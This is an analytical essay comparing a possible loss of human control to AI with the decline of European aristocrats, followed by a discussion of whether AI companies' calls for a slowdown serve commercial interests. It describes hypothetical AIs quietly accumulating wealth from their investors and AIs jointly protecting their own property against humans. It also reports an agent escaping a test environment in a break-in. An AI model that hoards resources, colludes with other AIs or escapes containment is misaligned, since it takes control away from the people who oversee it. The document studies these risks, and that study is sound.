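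Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that owning capital would keep humans in charge, because it did not do so for aristocrats. Before industrialisation, aristocrats ran the government and controlled most of the land, which was the main form of capital. They seemed well placed to own railways and factories because these needed enormous investments. Millidge writes that within 100 to 200 years aristocrats had become at best a minor force.

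He explains this partly by a change in the kind of capital that mattered. Factories earned more than land and could expand much faster, so someone who started with a loan and one factory could overtake a landowner. The most valuable property in an AI economy might likewise be something that few people today own or can even name.

Millidge argues that nobody can really guard against this by buying a small piece of everything. A fund that tracks the stock market holds today's large companies, while much of the growth in a new economy comes from firms that are not yet listed. Some of those firms fund their growth from their own profits and need little outside money.

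Owners also lose value to people who know more than they do. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that took nearly everything the tenant could spare. He did not know what a factory on the same field would earn. If a farmer would pay 100 pounds a year and a factory would earn 1,000, a landlord who asked for 200 would think he had done well, while the industrialist kept 800. Millidge expects AIs that understand their work better than their human investors to build up savings in the same way. The law does not currently let an AI own anything, so this would require a change in the law or somebody willing to hold the money.

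Even a small leak adds up. Suppose that humans own everything at first and that each time the economy doubles, AIs keep a fraction L of the new wealth that human property generates. After n doublings, the human share is

(1 − L/2)ⁿ

If L is one half, humans own about 6 percent of the economy after ten doublings. But the economy is then 1,024 times larger, so they are about 58 times richer than at the start. If L is only 1 percent, their share takes about 138 doublings to fall by half. That is more than 3,000 years at a growth rate of 3 percent, but only about 64 years at Hanson's fiftyfold pace. How soon humans lose their position depends on L and the growth rate, and both are unknown. Millidge expects people to live much better during the transition than they do now, but to lose control over what comes after it.

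Matthew Barnett agrees with nearly all of Millidge's analysis but draws a different conclusion. He later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so he stands to gain if people are reassured about AI. Barnett points out that eighteenth-century aristocrats could have tried to stop industrialisation and might have kept their rank for a few more decades. But the interests of individual aristocrats did not always match those of their class. Many probably gained from industrial reforms, and some became industrialists. Humans could likewise gain from an economy that AIs run, come to regard some AIs as people, and perhaps join them by uploading their minds to computers. He concludes that it would not necessarily be bad for humanity to lose its power peacefully.

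Swedish nobles behaved much as Barnett describes. For centuries only they could own the tax-exempt land around their manors. According to *The Wealth of the Richest* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2017), they were divided when the Swedish parliament considered opening this land to commoners, in laws it passed in 1789 and 1809, partly because more buyers would mean a higher price for anyone who wanted to sell. The Russian and Austro-Hungarian landowners in Acemoglu and Robinson's account acted more like a class, blocking industry to keep political power.

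### What happened to noble wealth and office

Neither Millidge nor Barnett gives figures for how aristocrats fared. Swedish officials listed and valued nearly everything a noble owned at death. Bengtsson and colleagues collected more than 200 of these inventories for each of four years, along with about 4,000 for commoners, and adjusted them to represent the living population, of which nobles made up less than half a percent.

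| Sweden | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average noble's wealth, as a multiple of the average Swede's | 60 | 22 | 29 | 19 |
| Nobles' share of private wealth | 29% | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| Middle-class (bourgeois) share of private wealth | 20% | 37% | 31% | 57% |
| Share of noble wealth owned by the richest tenth of nobles | 70% | 58% | 81% | 82% |

Nobles' share of wealth shrank, as Millidge's argument implies it would, but most of the fall seems to have come before 1800, when Sweden had hardly any modern industry. The size of that early drop is doubtful because the sample for 1800 contains unusually few high-ranking nobles, and because in 1750 a single baron, Johan Sack, was 35 times richer than the average noble. The fall from 10 to 5 percent between 1850 and 1900, when industry was spreading, is better evidence for Millidge's argument.

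The averages also don't show the growing differences in wealth within the nobility. About 10 percent of nobles were poorer than the average Swede in 1750, compared with about 40 percent in 1900. Counts and barons were about three times as rich as nobles without titles in 1750 and about five times as rich in 1900.

Counts and barons did this while increasing land from 37 to 69 percent of their wealth. Untitled nobles shifted away from land, and loans, shares and other investments rose from 23 to 53 percent of their wealth. This counts against the idea that aristocrats declined because they owned the wrong kind of capital. The price of Swedish farmland more than quadrupled in each half of the nineteenth century, far outpacing consumer prices, probably because a growing population needed more food. Bengtsson and colleagues suspect that the untitled nobles bought shares because they had no chance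 to buy the large estates, so they didn't necessarily invest badly.

British peers kept their fortunes for longer. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, used the probate records of 3,074 hereditary peers, which give the total value of what each left at death. The peers' wealth began to decline only after the First World War, although farmland had already lost almost two thirds of its value since the 1870s. Bond and Morton infer that peers had moved much of their money out of land by then. The evidence is indirect, because the records don't list individual assets. The totals also leave out land under family settlements, which covered many of the great estates, so it is less surprising that Bond and Morton found no link between peers' wealth and farmland prices.

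In The Conversation, Bond and Morton estimate that the average peer's wealth fell from more than £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million later, in today's money. The share of British wealth owned by the richest 1 percent also fell, from about 70 percent at the end of the nineteenth century to less than 20 percent in the early 1980s. In 1920 the government doubled the top rate of inheritance tax to 40 percent, and peers who inherited after that left less. These figures may overstate the decline, because peers had more reason to give money away before they died or to put it in trusts. The decline came more than a century after the first factories, so taxes and war seem to explain it better than industrialisation does.

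Aristocrats did not always lose wealth and political power at the same time. In Britain, the House of Lords lost its veto over budgets in 1911, when its members were close to their richest. Most hereditary peers lost their seats in 1999, and History Today reports that Parliament passed a bill in March 2026 to remove the rest. Swedish nobles lost their exclusive right to the 120 highest public posts in 1809, but they continued to dominate high office even as their share of the country's wealth shrank.

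Even rules that favour wealth may not protect those who were rich when the rules began. Prussia gave more weight to the votes of people who paid more tax. *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-Class Franchise* uses roll-call votes from 1867 to 1903 to challenge historians' usual assumption that this kept the Prussian parliament conservative. A landowner could lose influence under such a rule if a factory owner in his district paid more tax.

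### Survivors, and new elites who were human

Some readers of Millidge's essay objected, with some justification, that aristocrats did rather well out of industrialisation. In 2004, members of the old nobility were still 31 of Sweden's 50 largest holders of arable land. But people notice the families that kept their castles and forget the Swedish nobles who ended up poorer than their neighbours. Russian nobles owned plenty of capital, but the Bolsheviks took their land in 1917 without compensation, and many nobles fled or died. British peers fared better largely because the people who took power from them still respected property, which is the protection Hanson relies on.

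The people who replaced the aristocrats were also human, which helped the aristocrats in several ways. Newcomers could marry into the old families, and commoners with noble spouses rose from 12 percent of the Swedish sample in 1750 to 23 percent in 1900. Factory workers ate food grown on nobles' land, which raised the land's value. Industrialists needed secure property rights for themselves, so they had a reason to respect other people's.

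AIs could not marry heiresses and would not eat bread, but they might want secure property rights if they owned anything. If they held most of the force, however, they could protect one another's property and ignore ours. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave a reason to hope that AIs would not act together. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they have never tried because they don't think of themselves as a group. AIs might be just as divided, and humans could then find allies among them. Another commenter replied that this assumes many AIs would reliably share our goals. If none did, humans might lose even if the AIs never united.

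### Gradual disempowerment

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, uses the same history as a warning. He co-wrote a paper on "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture step by step, even if every AI did what its owner asked. He told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that English aristocrats mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth, even though they owned the land, had the political connections and could see industry growing. He believed they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Bond and Morton's figures show a much larger fall, but it came later, which weakens the case that industrialization caused it.

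Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their people well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed them. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. If AI did the producing and the fighting, governments would lose this reason to treat people well. Most people would depend on payments from the state and would have plenty of time to campaign for larger ones. A government that allowed all the resulting protests might struggle to compete with one that restricted them. If the total available for payments were fixed, people would also have a motive to silence each other, since one group's gain would come out of another's share.

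If Duvenaud is right, the danger is greater than the history of the aristocracy suggests. Industrialisation made landowners less important and workers and soldiers more important, so one group of humans lost power and a much larger one gained it. If AI made all human work unnecessary, there might be no group of humans that gained power.

Duvenaud expects the early stages to be pleasant, with cheap goods and excellent services. The danger would come after the economy had doubled many times and land or energy had become scarce. A family living on an acre might then seem wasteful, if the same sunlight could power millions of artificial minds. A family that owned its acre could grow rich from the rising price, as the Swedish counts did, but only if the law still protected its ownership. Duvenaud doubts that it would, though he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not collect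 a small rent forever. He thinks there is a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. That figure is his own judgement and covers both gradual disempowerment and faster takeovers, which he still worries about.

### Rank and survival

Barnett suspects that people who insist on human control resemble aristocrats who were loyal to their class. The comparison may be fair to people who only mind that humans would matter less, but it isn't fair to those who mind dying. A duke who lost his seat in the Lords could still bring up his children, and a person who wants to live is not claiming to be better than anyone else. Barnett defends only a peaceful loss of power, so much of his disagreement with people who fear AI is about whether the transition would stay peaceful.

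Barnett also predicts that his view will become more popular. One commenter agreed, but expected that most of its new supporters would not be human, since whoever takes over is usually glad to have done so. Carlsmith's point about the Greeks is similar, that the winners' approval is no evidence of whether the losers should have resisted. Carlsmith also rejects the charge that people who worry about AI are prejudiced against silicon. He says many of those who worry most readily accept that a conscious AI's suffering would matter, but are afraid of what AIs might do.

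Duvenaud thinks humans should keep control long enough to decide such questions for themselves. If they concluded that some AIs deserved the future more than humans did, they could still hand it over, but if they gave it up too soon, they might never get it back. Wiblin objected that if some things are good whatever people think of them, machines could create a good future that no human had endorsed. Duvenaud agreed that this was possible, but thought that if humanity had died out, something else had probably gone badly wrong.

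Aristocrats and humans also differ in whom their resistance harms. When Russian landowners delayed the railways, much of the harm fell on peasants who would have been better off with them. If humanity delays AI, humans themselves will wait longer for new medicines, though the delay would also harm AIs if they turned out to have interests of their own.

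## How leading AI companies could gain from alarm

The landowners who blocked railways and factories were resisting technologies that would have made other people powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI warn about a technology they sell, so anyone who attributes their warnings to self-interest has to show how alarm could benefit the companies.

Critics have suggested four ways leading AI companies could gain from alarm. Safety rules could cost smaller rivals more than they cost the leaders. Warnings of danger could advertise how powerful a product is. Talk of a future catastrophe could draw attention away from harms AI already does. An agreement to slow down could work as a cartel, in which competitors agree not to compete. All four came up in an argument that began in September 2026 and was still going on in December.

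### The pacing dispute

On Saturday 12 September, a few days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the danger of AI, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, as quoted in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). His second was the break-in at Hugging Face. The Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that he hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before models became critically capable.

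Under his plan, each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, including desks, badges and laptops. Anthropic promised to do this whatever the others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

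The second step raised a legal problem, because American law limits when competitors can agree to produce less. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Amodei's rivals supported him within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access, in a post that Financial Express reproduced in *'We must slow the pace'*. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed a variation of the plan, as Miller notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026).

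David Sacks answered on X the next day, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) prints in full. He told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, which he said they could do without anybody's permission because they already had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence". He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel, and of wanting evaluators to police competitors who were not even at the frontier. He wrote that they would earn goodwill if they slowed down by themselves, and that if they didn't, everyone would know they had been after regulatory capture.

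Others made similar accusations. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies that enforce American competition law, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of a request for regulation together with an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

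By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The alleged victims were people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to discuss it.

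On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and in October the administration described that request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Both had filed confidentially over the summer, at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering.

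Eleven days later Amodei published his second essay, which asked Congress for a law requiring companies to assess risks, submit to audits, admit evaluators, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The law would also let the government block a model's training or release. On the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Congress had still passed nothing, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report from 2 December.

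### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule or practice that burdens its competitors more than itself. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused some AI executives of seeking this kind of advantage. Borrowing from Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, he called chief executives bootleggers if they would make more money when the government protected them from start-ups and free software. Andreessen's own firm invests in start-ups, so he had a stake too.

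Suppose a rule requires testing, audits and legal work that cost an AI company $10 million a year, whatever its size. Among the companies the rule covers, those with less revenue would spend a larger share of it on compliance.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if it covers only firms above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% of revenue | Nothing |
| Just over $500 million | 2% | 2% |
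| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The largest firm could gain from the rule even though it also pays. If it keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit, it recovers the $10 million once the rule shifts $50 million in sales to it from weaker rivals. Those sales equal a tenth of one percent of its revenue, so the rule would not have to hurt competitors much.

For regulation to favour leading AI companies over smaller rivals, most of the cost of complying has to be fixed rather than rise with sales, and the rule has to cover companies that compete for the same customers. A company with this aim would push for licences and extensive paperwork, oppose exemptions for small firms, and try to make its own practices the legal standard. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major labs already test their models before release. A duty to test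 would therefore add little to their costs and more to the costs of companies that don't.

A revenue threshold of $500 million spares start-ups but creates a problem for firms just above it. A firm whose revenue grows from $495 million to $505 million spends the entire increase on compliance, so it might prefer to stay below the threshold or sell itself to one of the leaders. Lawmakers could avoid this by phasing the duties in, or by charging every firm the same share of revenue for government testing. At 0.02 percent, a firm with $50 million in revenue would pay $10,000.

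In his reply to the second essay, Sacks focused more on how many models a company has than on the company's size. He called the costs of Amodei's plan "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models. He said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If a rule cost $1 million per model, a lab with five models would pay $5 million, while a firm that adapted 200 models for hospitals and banks would pay $200 million.

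This would be a serious objection to a law that covered every model, but Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to reduce the hurdles for smaller ones. Coverage could still spread to smaller models, which Ya Libnan says have long worried safety advocates, particularly those that anyone can download and alter.

The theory is least convincing for the rivals that matter most to Anthropic. Google can afford any auditor. A newcomer that wants to train a frontier model must first pay for computing power, and Anthropic's own deals for it total $500 billion, according to a critic's list in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Compared with that, $10 million a year for audits is no barrier. But audits could cost much more. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture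 as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, four times the revenue of the small firm in the table.

Open-weight models are a more plausible target. Their developers often give them away and so have less revenue to pay auditors, and a rule requiring companies to be able to withdraw a faulty model would exclude open weights altogether. The American Conservative suspects that these models are the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic's business, though it concedes that Amodei's essay does not mention them.

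If a speed limit applied only to models that advance the frontier, it would burden leading companies more than small rivals, unlike an audit. If a delay to its next model cost the $50 billion firm just 1 percent of a year's sales, it would lose $500 million, fifty times the cost of complying with an audit. A company two years behind the frontier would lose nothing. The limit could still help a leader by stopping a close competitor from overtaking it.

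Exempting small firms also leaves open who writes the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, argues that rules for frontier labs alone let those labs draft them and then keep competitors out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In *The "Safety" Cartel*, the newsletter aicentral says this could happen without any obvious abuse, because a company that helps set safety standards for a type of model gains influence over when a competitor's model may go on sale.

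The choice of evaluator matters for the same reason. Amodei suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative reports that some of METR's money comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. These ties are a good reason to let somebody other than Anthropic choose the evaluators, but they are not evidence that METR has been lenient with any company.

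An Anthropic spokesperson answered in the Los Angeles Times that the company has been asking for regulation for several years. That makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the danger to help its share sale, though a company can want protection from competitors for years. Sacks also accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would override product liability. On that point, Amodei writes in his second essay that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes.

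### Danger as an advertisement

A company that says its model could break into any bank is also saying that the model is extremely good with software, whereas a carmaker that admits its brakes may fail gives nobody a reason to buy the car. For the AI company's warning to work as an advertisement, buyers or investors have to take the danger as a sign of ability and expect somebody else to suffer the harm.

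Only some dangers make a model look impressive. Skill at hacking or biology does, but a tendency to invent legal cases is just embarrassing. A company using danger as publicity would therefore talk mostly about the impressive dangers, and most of all when it had something to sell. It would also avoid expensive precautions.

Sacks made this accusation on the *All-In* podcast in May 2025. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes him as saying that Anthropic chose "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". He accepted that mass job losses and a loss of control were reasonable to worry about, but said there was no evidence for worry on that scale.

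Some of what Anthropic has published since then fits the theory. On 30 November 2026, the day of Amodei's second essay, it disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency group. The announcement could make the public more cautious and also impress investors. But keeping quiet about the flaw would hardly have been more responsible.

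The timing of the warnings is also consistent with commercial motives. Karpf points out that in September Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was telling investors that it could sell to a market worth $30 trillion. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the share listing. PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes thinks the calls for caution were meant to present the leading companies as the safest investments.

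Rolfes describes a different sales pitch, though. A company can claim that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous or that the company is careful enough to be trusted, and an accident in its own laboratory supports only the first claim. Sacks wrote that after the Hugging Face break-in it was "simply good business" for the labs to give up some power for predictability. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that people won't buy a dangerous product. If Sacks and Zuckerberg are right, warnings about agents that disobey should frighten customers away, even if investors find the same agents exciting.

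Parekh reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) that Anthropic's shares dipped below their $83 issue price the week before the second essay, then rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the day it appeared. So announcing a delay to the next model did not obviously hurt the company. But investors may have been responding to the power the essay implied, the prospect of rules that hold back rivals, or some unrelated news, and one morning's trading can't show which.

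Another difficulty is that a company with a mediocre model can call it terrifying too, without spending anything. Economists expect buyers to ignore such claims and to notice signals that are expensive to send and to copy. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) applies this to the three steps of Amodei's plan. Giving outsiders free access to the company and letting them publish bad news costs money and reduces secrecy, so the promise is credible. The other two steps are demands that also bind competitors.

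The labs have found the promise hard to keep in full. Thezvi, who praised it, reports that they have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, have not shown them everything an employee can see.

Amodei answers the charge that Anthropic's alarm is only talk by listing decisions that cost the company money. According to thezvi, they include delaying a powerful model called Mythos, filtering out biology questions very aggressively, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei concedes that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, whose own list includes its enormous computing deals and its abandonment of an earlier promise to stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Both lists are accurate but incomplete, and together they suggest that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for the sake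 of caution, but not its position in the AI race.

### Drawing attention from present harms

Sacks thinks alarm will bring too much regulation of AI, but critics on the left think it has helped the companies avoid regulation.

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was deadly. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, begins with this meeting in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). He writes that technology companies still plead a lack of evidence when accused of designing addictive products, but their executives insist that AI might one day end civilisation. In his account, even the nuclear industry always played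 down its dangers.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. An American government document from 2016 and a European one from 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023 Musk and other executives signed an open letter asking for a pause in training new language models, but none of them paused. The statement on extinction followed in May. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words in a speech and praised the voluntary rules American companies had drawn up. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which dealt with documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril believes that talk of extinction made those problems look small, and says von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of the law.

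ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could also explain the sequence. A politician who had ignored the far-off risks of AI in 2021 might have taken them up in 2023 simply because she had tried it. The AI Act also kept its rules on discrimination and deepfakes when it became law in 2024. The Commission proposed delaying and loosening parts of it in November 2025, but that was more than two years after the speech and could have had many other causes. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the companies noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that there was a plot.

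The strategy could succeed only if attention is scarce, so that time spent on extinction reduces the time spent on surveillance. The rules that people demand against future dangers would also have to cost the companies less, or arrive later, than rules against present ones. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no such displacement of attention among the general public, but it might still occur in a parliamentary committee, which has more issues competing for its time than a person answering a survey.

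Sarah Shoker sees AI companies doing what a company would do to distract people, which is to talk about the distant future and offer voluntary promises about the present. The neglected subjects include military AI, mass surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres, and she thinks the industry is more comfortable when people talk about something else. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests AI models, told the Los Angeles Times that the companies were choosing evaluators to grade them instead of asking for more oversight from the agency. Amodei's second essay weakens this point, since it asks for tests by government bodies or licensed auditors, and for a regulator that can forbid a release.

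The warnings of September 2026 fit the theory poorly because they cited incidents that had already happened. Amodei used the Hugging Face break-in as his main example, and Anthropic admitted to similar incidents of its own. A company trying to hide its present failures would not normally cite them as evidence.

Il Foglio suggests that the warnings could still distract in a subtler way. The newspaper accepts that the break-in was a real problem, but questions whether stopping an agent from escaping a badly configured test environment requires a global agreement on the pace of technology. It would prefer certified containment, rapid incident reporting, and full liability for careless releases. On this view, the companies are open about the harm, but they propose a remedy so large and distant that these ordinary measures get less attention.

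Lawmakers can deal with both kinds of harm. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) accept that special rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary. They add that such rules will not address market concentration or corporate surveillance, and they want a new agency with power over both.

The companies reply that safety is a present concern. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois pointed out that the company had paused training its most advanced models, and said that people want to know AI "is being developed safely".

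Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar-sounding complaint, that the companies' talk dissipates political will, but he believes the future danger is real and urgent. Frightened people press politicians to act. If the companies then announce evaluators, essays and a ceremony at the White House, the politicians can conclude that someone is dealing with the matter. Kokotajlo fears that governments will applaud the talk of extinction and do nothing, rather than take it too seriously, as Kayser-Bril fears.

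The autumn of 2026 partly fits Kokotajlo's account. The accord was voluntary, and no law followed. But Trump opposed new rules from the start, so there might have been no law even if the companies had said nothing. Karpf points out a weakness in the first essay that would also matter to Kokotajlo. Amodei compared his evaluators to the examiners the government places inside banks, but banks listen to examiners because the government can punish banks that don't. The second essay asked for powers of that kind. To answer Kokotajlo, the companies would also have to use their political influence to get the government those powers.

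### A slowdown as a cartel

A cartel usually raises prices by restricting how much its members sell. AI companies could instead agree to improve their products more slowly, which would save them a lot of money on computers and researchers.

Suppose two leading labs, A and B, each make $10 billion a year in profit while racing. If both slow down, they spend less and make $15 billion each. If only one slows down, its customers leave for the other. The table gives A's profit first, in billions.

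| | B races | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 10 and 10 | 20 and 2 |
| A slows down | 2 and 20 | 15 and 15 |

A and B each make more money by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although both would be $5 billion better off if they slowed down together. An enforceable agreement to slow down would give them that money, but their customers would get worse models than they would have without it.

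Two companies that sincerely feared their own products would be in the same position. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September, wrote that safety researchers "feel their companies are trapped in a race". A lab that slows down alone loses its customers without making the world much safer, because its rival carries on. So we would expect both greedy and frightened companies to ask for permission to coordinate.

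This also answers part of Sacks's challenge. He told the companies that they needed nobody's permission, then said the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But antitrust law may forbid two competitors from making such an agreement. Jensen Huang, whose own company would sell fewer chips if everyone slowed down, told Trump that companies can choose to pace themselves. His position avoids the contradiction by leaving the decision to each company, but he does not explain why a company would choose to be the one that makes $2 billion.

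A cartel works only if it includes most of the companies that customers could turn to and its members can catch each other cheating. Embedded evaluators could help detect cheating, since they would see how fast each lab was training its models. Companies outside the cartel are the greater problem. Google released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Meta had not joined in. Amodei himself estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and China's state-run *Global Times* dismissed his plan as an attempt at "regulatory monopolies", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

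A slowdown would therefore require the government to restrain companies that don't join voluntarily. Amodei similarly calls regulation of every American frontier company the most effective method. Cartels have often wanted the government to restrain outsiders too, as the airlines in Stigler's account did. But a safety measure would also achieve little if the most reckless company could ignore it.

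*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes two ways American courts judge such an agreement under the Sherman Act of 1890. If its only purpose is to restrict production, it is automatically illegal, and a good motive is unlikely to save it. If it is part of a legitimate joint project, the court weighs its benefits to competition against its harms. A promise to "collectively slow capability development" would look much worse to a judge than a promise to share safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, claiming that such bidding would endanger the public, and in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defense.

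European regulators fined several carmakers about a billion dollars, according to Clubic, for something closer to an agreement on pace. The carmakers were allowed to work together on cleaner exhaust systems, but they also agreed not to make the exhaust any cleaner than the law required. They held back an improvement that protected the public, whereas the AI companies say they would hold back abilities that endanger it.

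Lawyers disagree about which description a court would accept. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies made their position harder to defend by announcing the delay itself, when they could have announced joint safety procedures and let the delay follow from them.

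Few specialists want the antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers from a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One recalled "a long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The companies have some reason to be unsure of the law, though, because the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and, according to aicentral, had not replaced them by July 2026.

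Sacks's test had a partial result on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for an exemption or for its rivals. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making them safer, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also begun to keep each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days. The leading American labs are a few months apart in the race, so a six-week delay is a real sacrifice.

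The 14-day delay is also limited. It is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, and he acknowledges that smaller experiments will continue and make up some of the lost time. The delay became public less than two weeks after investors had put $81.3 billion into Anthropic, when the company could easily afford to wait. Still, Anthropic did part of what Sacks had asked for, and he called its plan regulatory capture anyway.

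The terms of any agreement would be better evidence of whether it served as a cartel than the motives of the people who sign it. Companies would find it hard to run a cartel through a limit that ended as soon as a model passed published safety tests, because any lab could escape the limit by making its model safer. A private cap on computing power with no end date would suit a cartel very well.

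## What AI companies and investors did when binding rules were proposed

Congress had passed no law on the pace of AI development by December 2026, but legislators in Europe and the American states had been writing binding rules for AI since 2021. AI companies and their investors had to decide whether to support each proposal, oppose it or ask for changes.

If frontier developers raise alarm to achieve regulatory capture, they would likely ask for licences and strict federal rules, which would keep newcomers out. If they gain more from reassurance, as the makers of leaded petrol did, they would likely oppose binding rules and offer voluntary ones. A company can also ask for one thing in public and another in private.

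A company might support strict rules or a slowdown either because it hopes to profit or because it fears AI's dangers, so opposition is better evidence of its motives than support is. A company that hoped to profit from strict rules would have little reason to oppose them, unless a particular bill did not suit it.

### The rules and who had to follow them

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the law came into force in August 2024. It requires most companies that offer a general-purpose model in Europe to document how they made it. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model carries large-scale risks, which the company must assess and reduce. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign, describes one way to comply.

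California's first attempt, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It makes developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not require audits. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, has similar thresholds.

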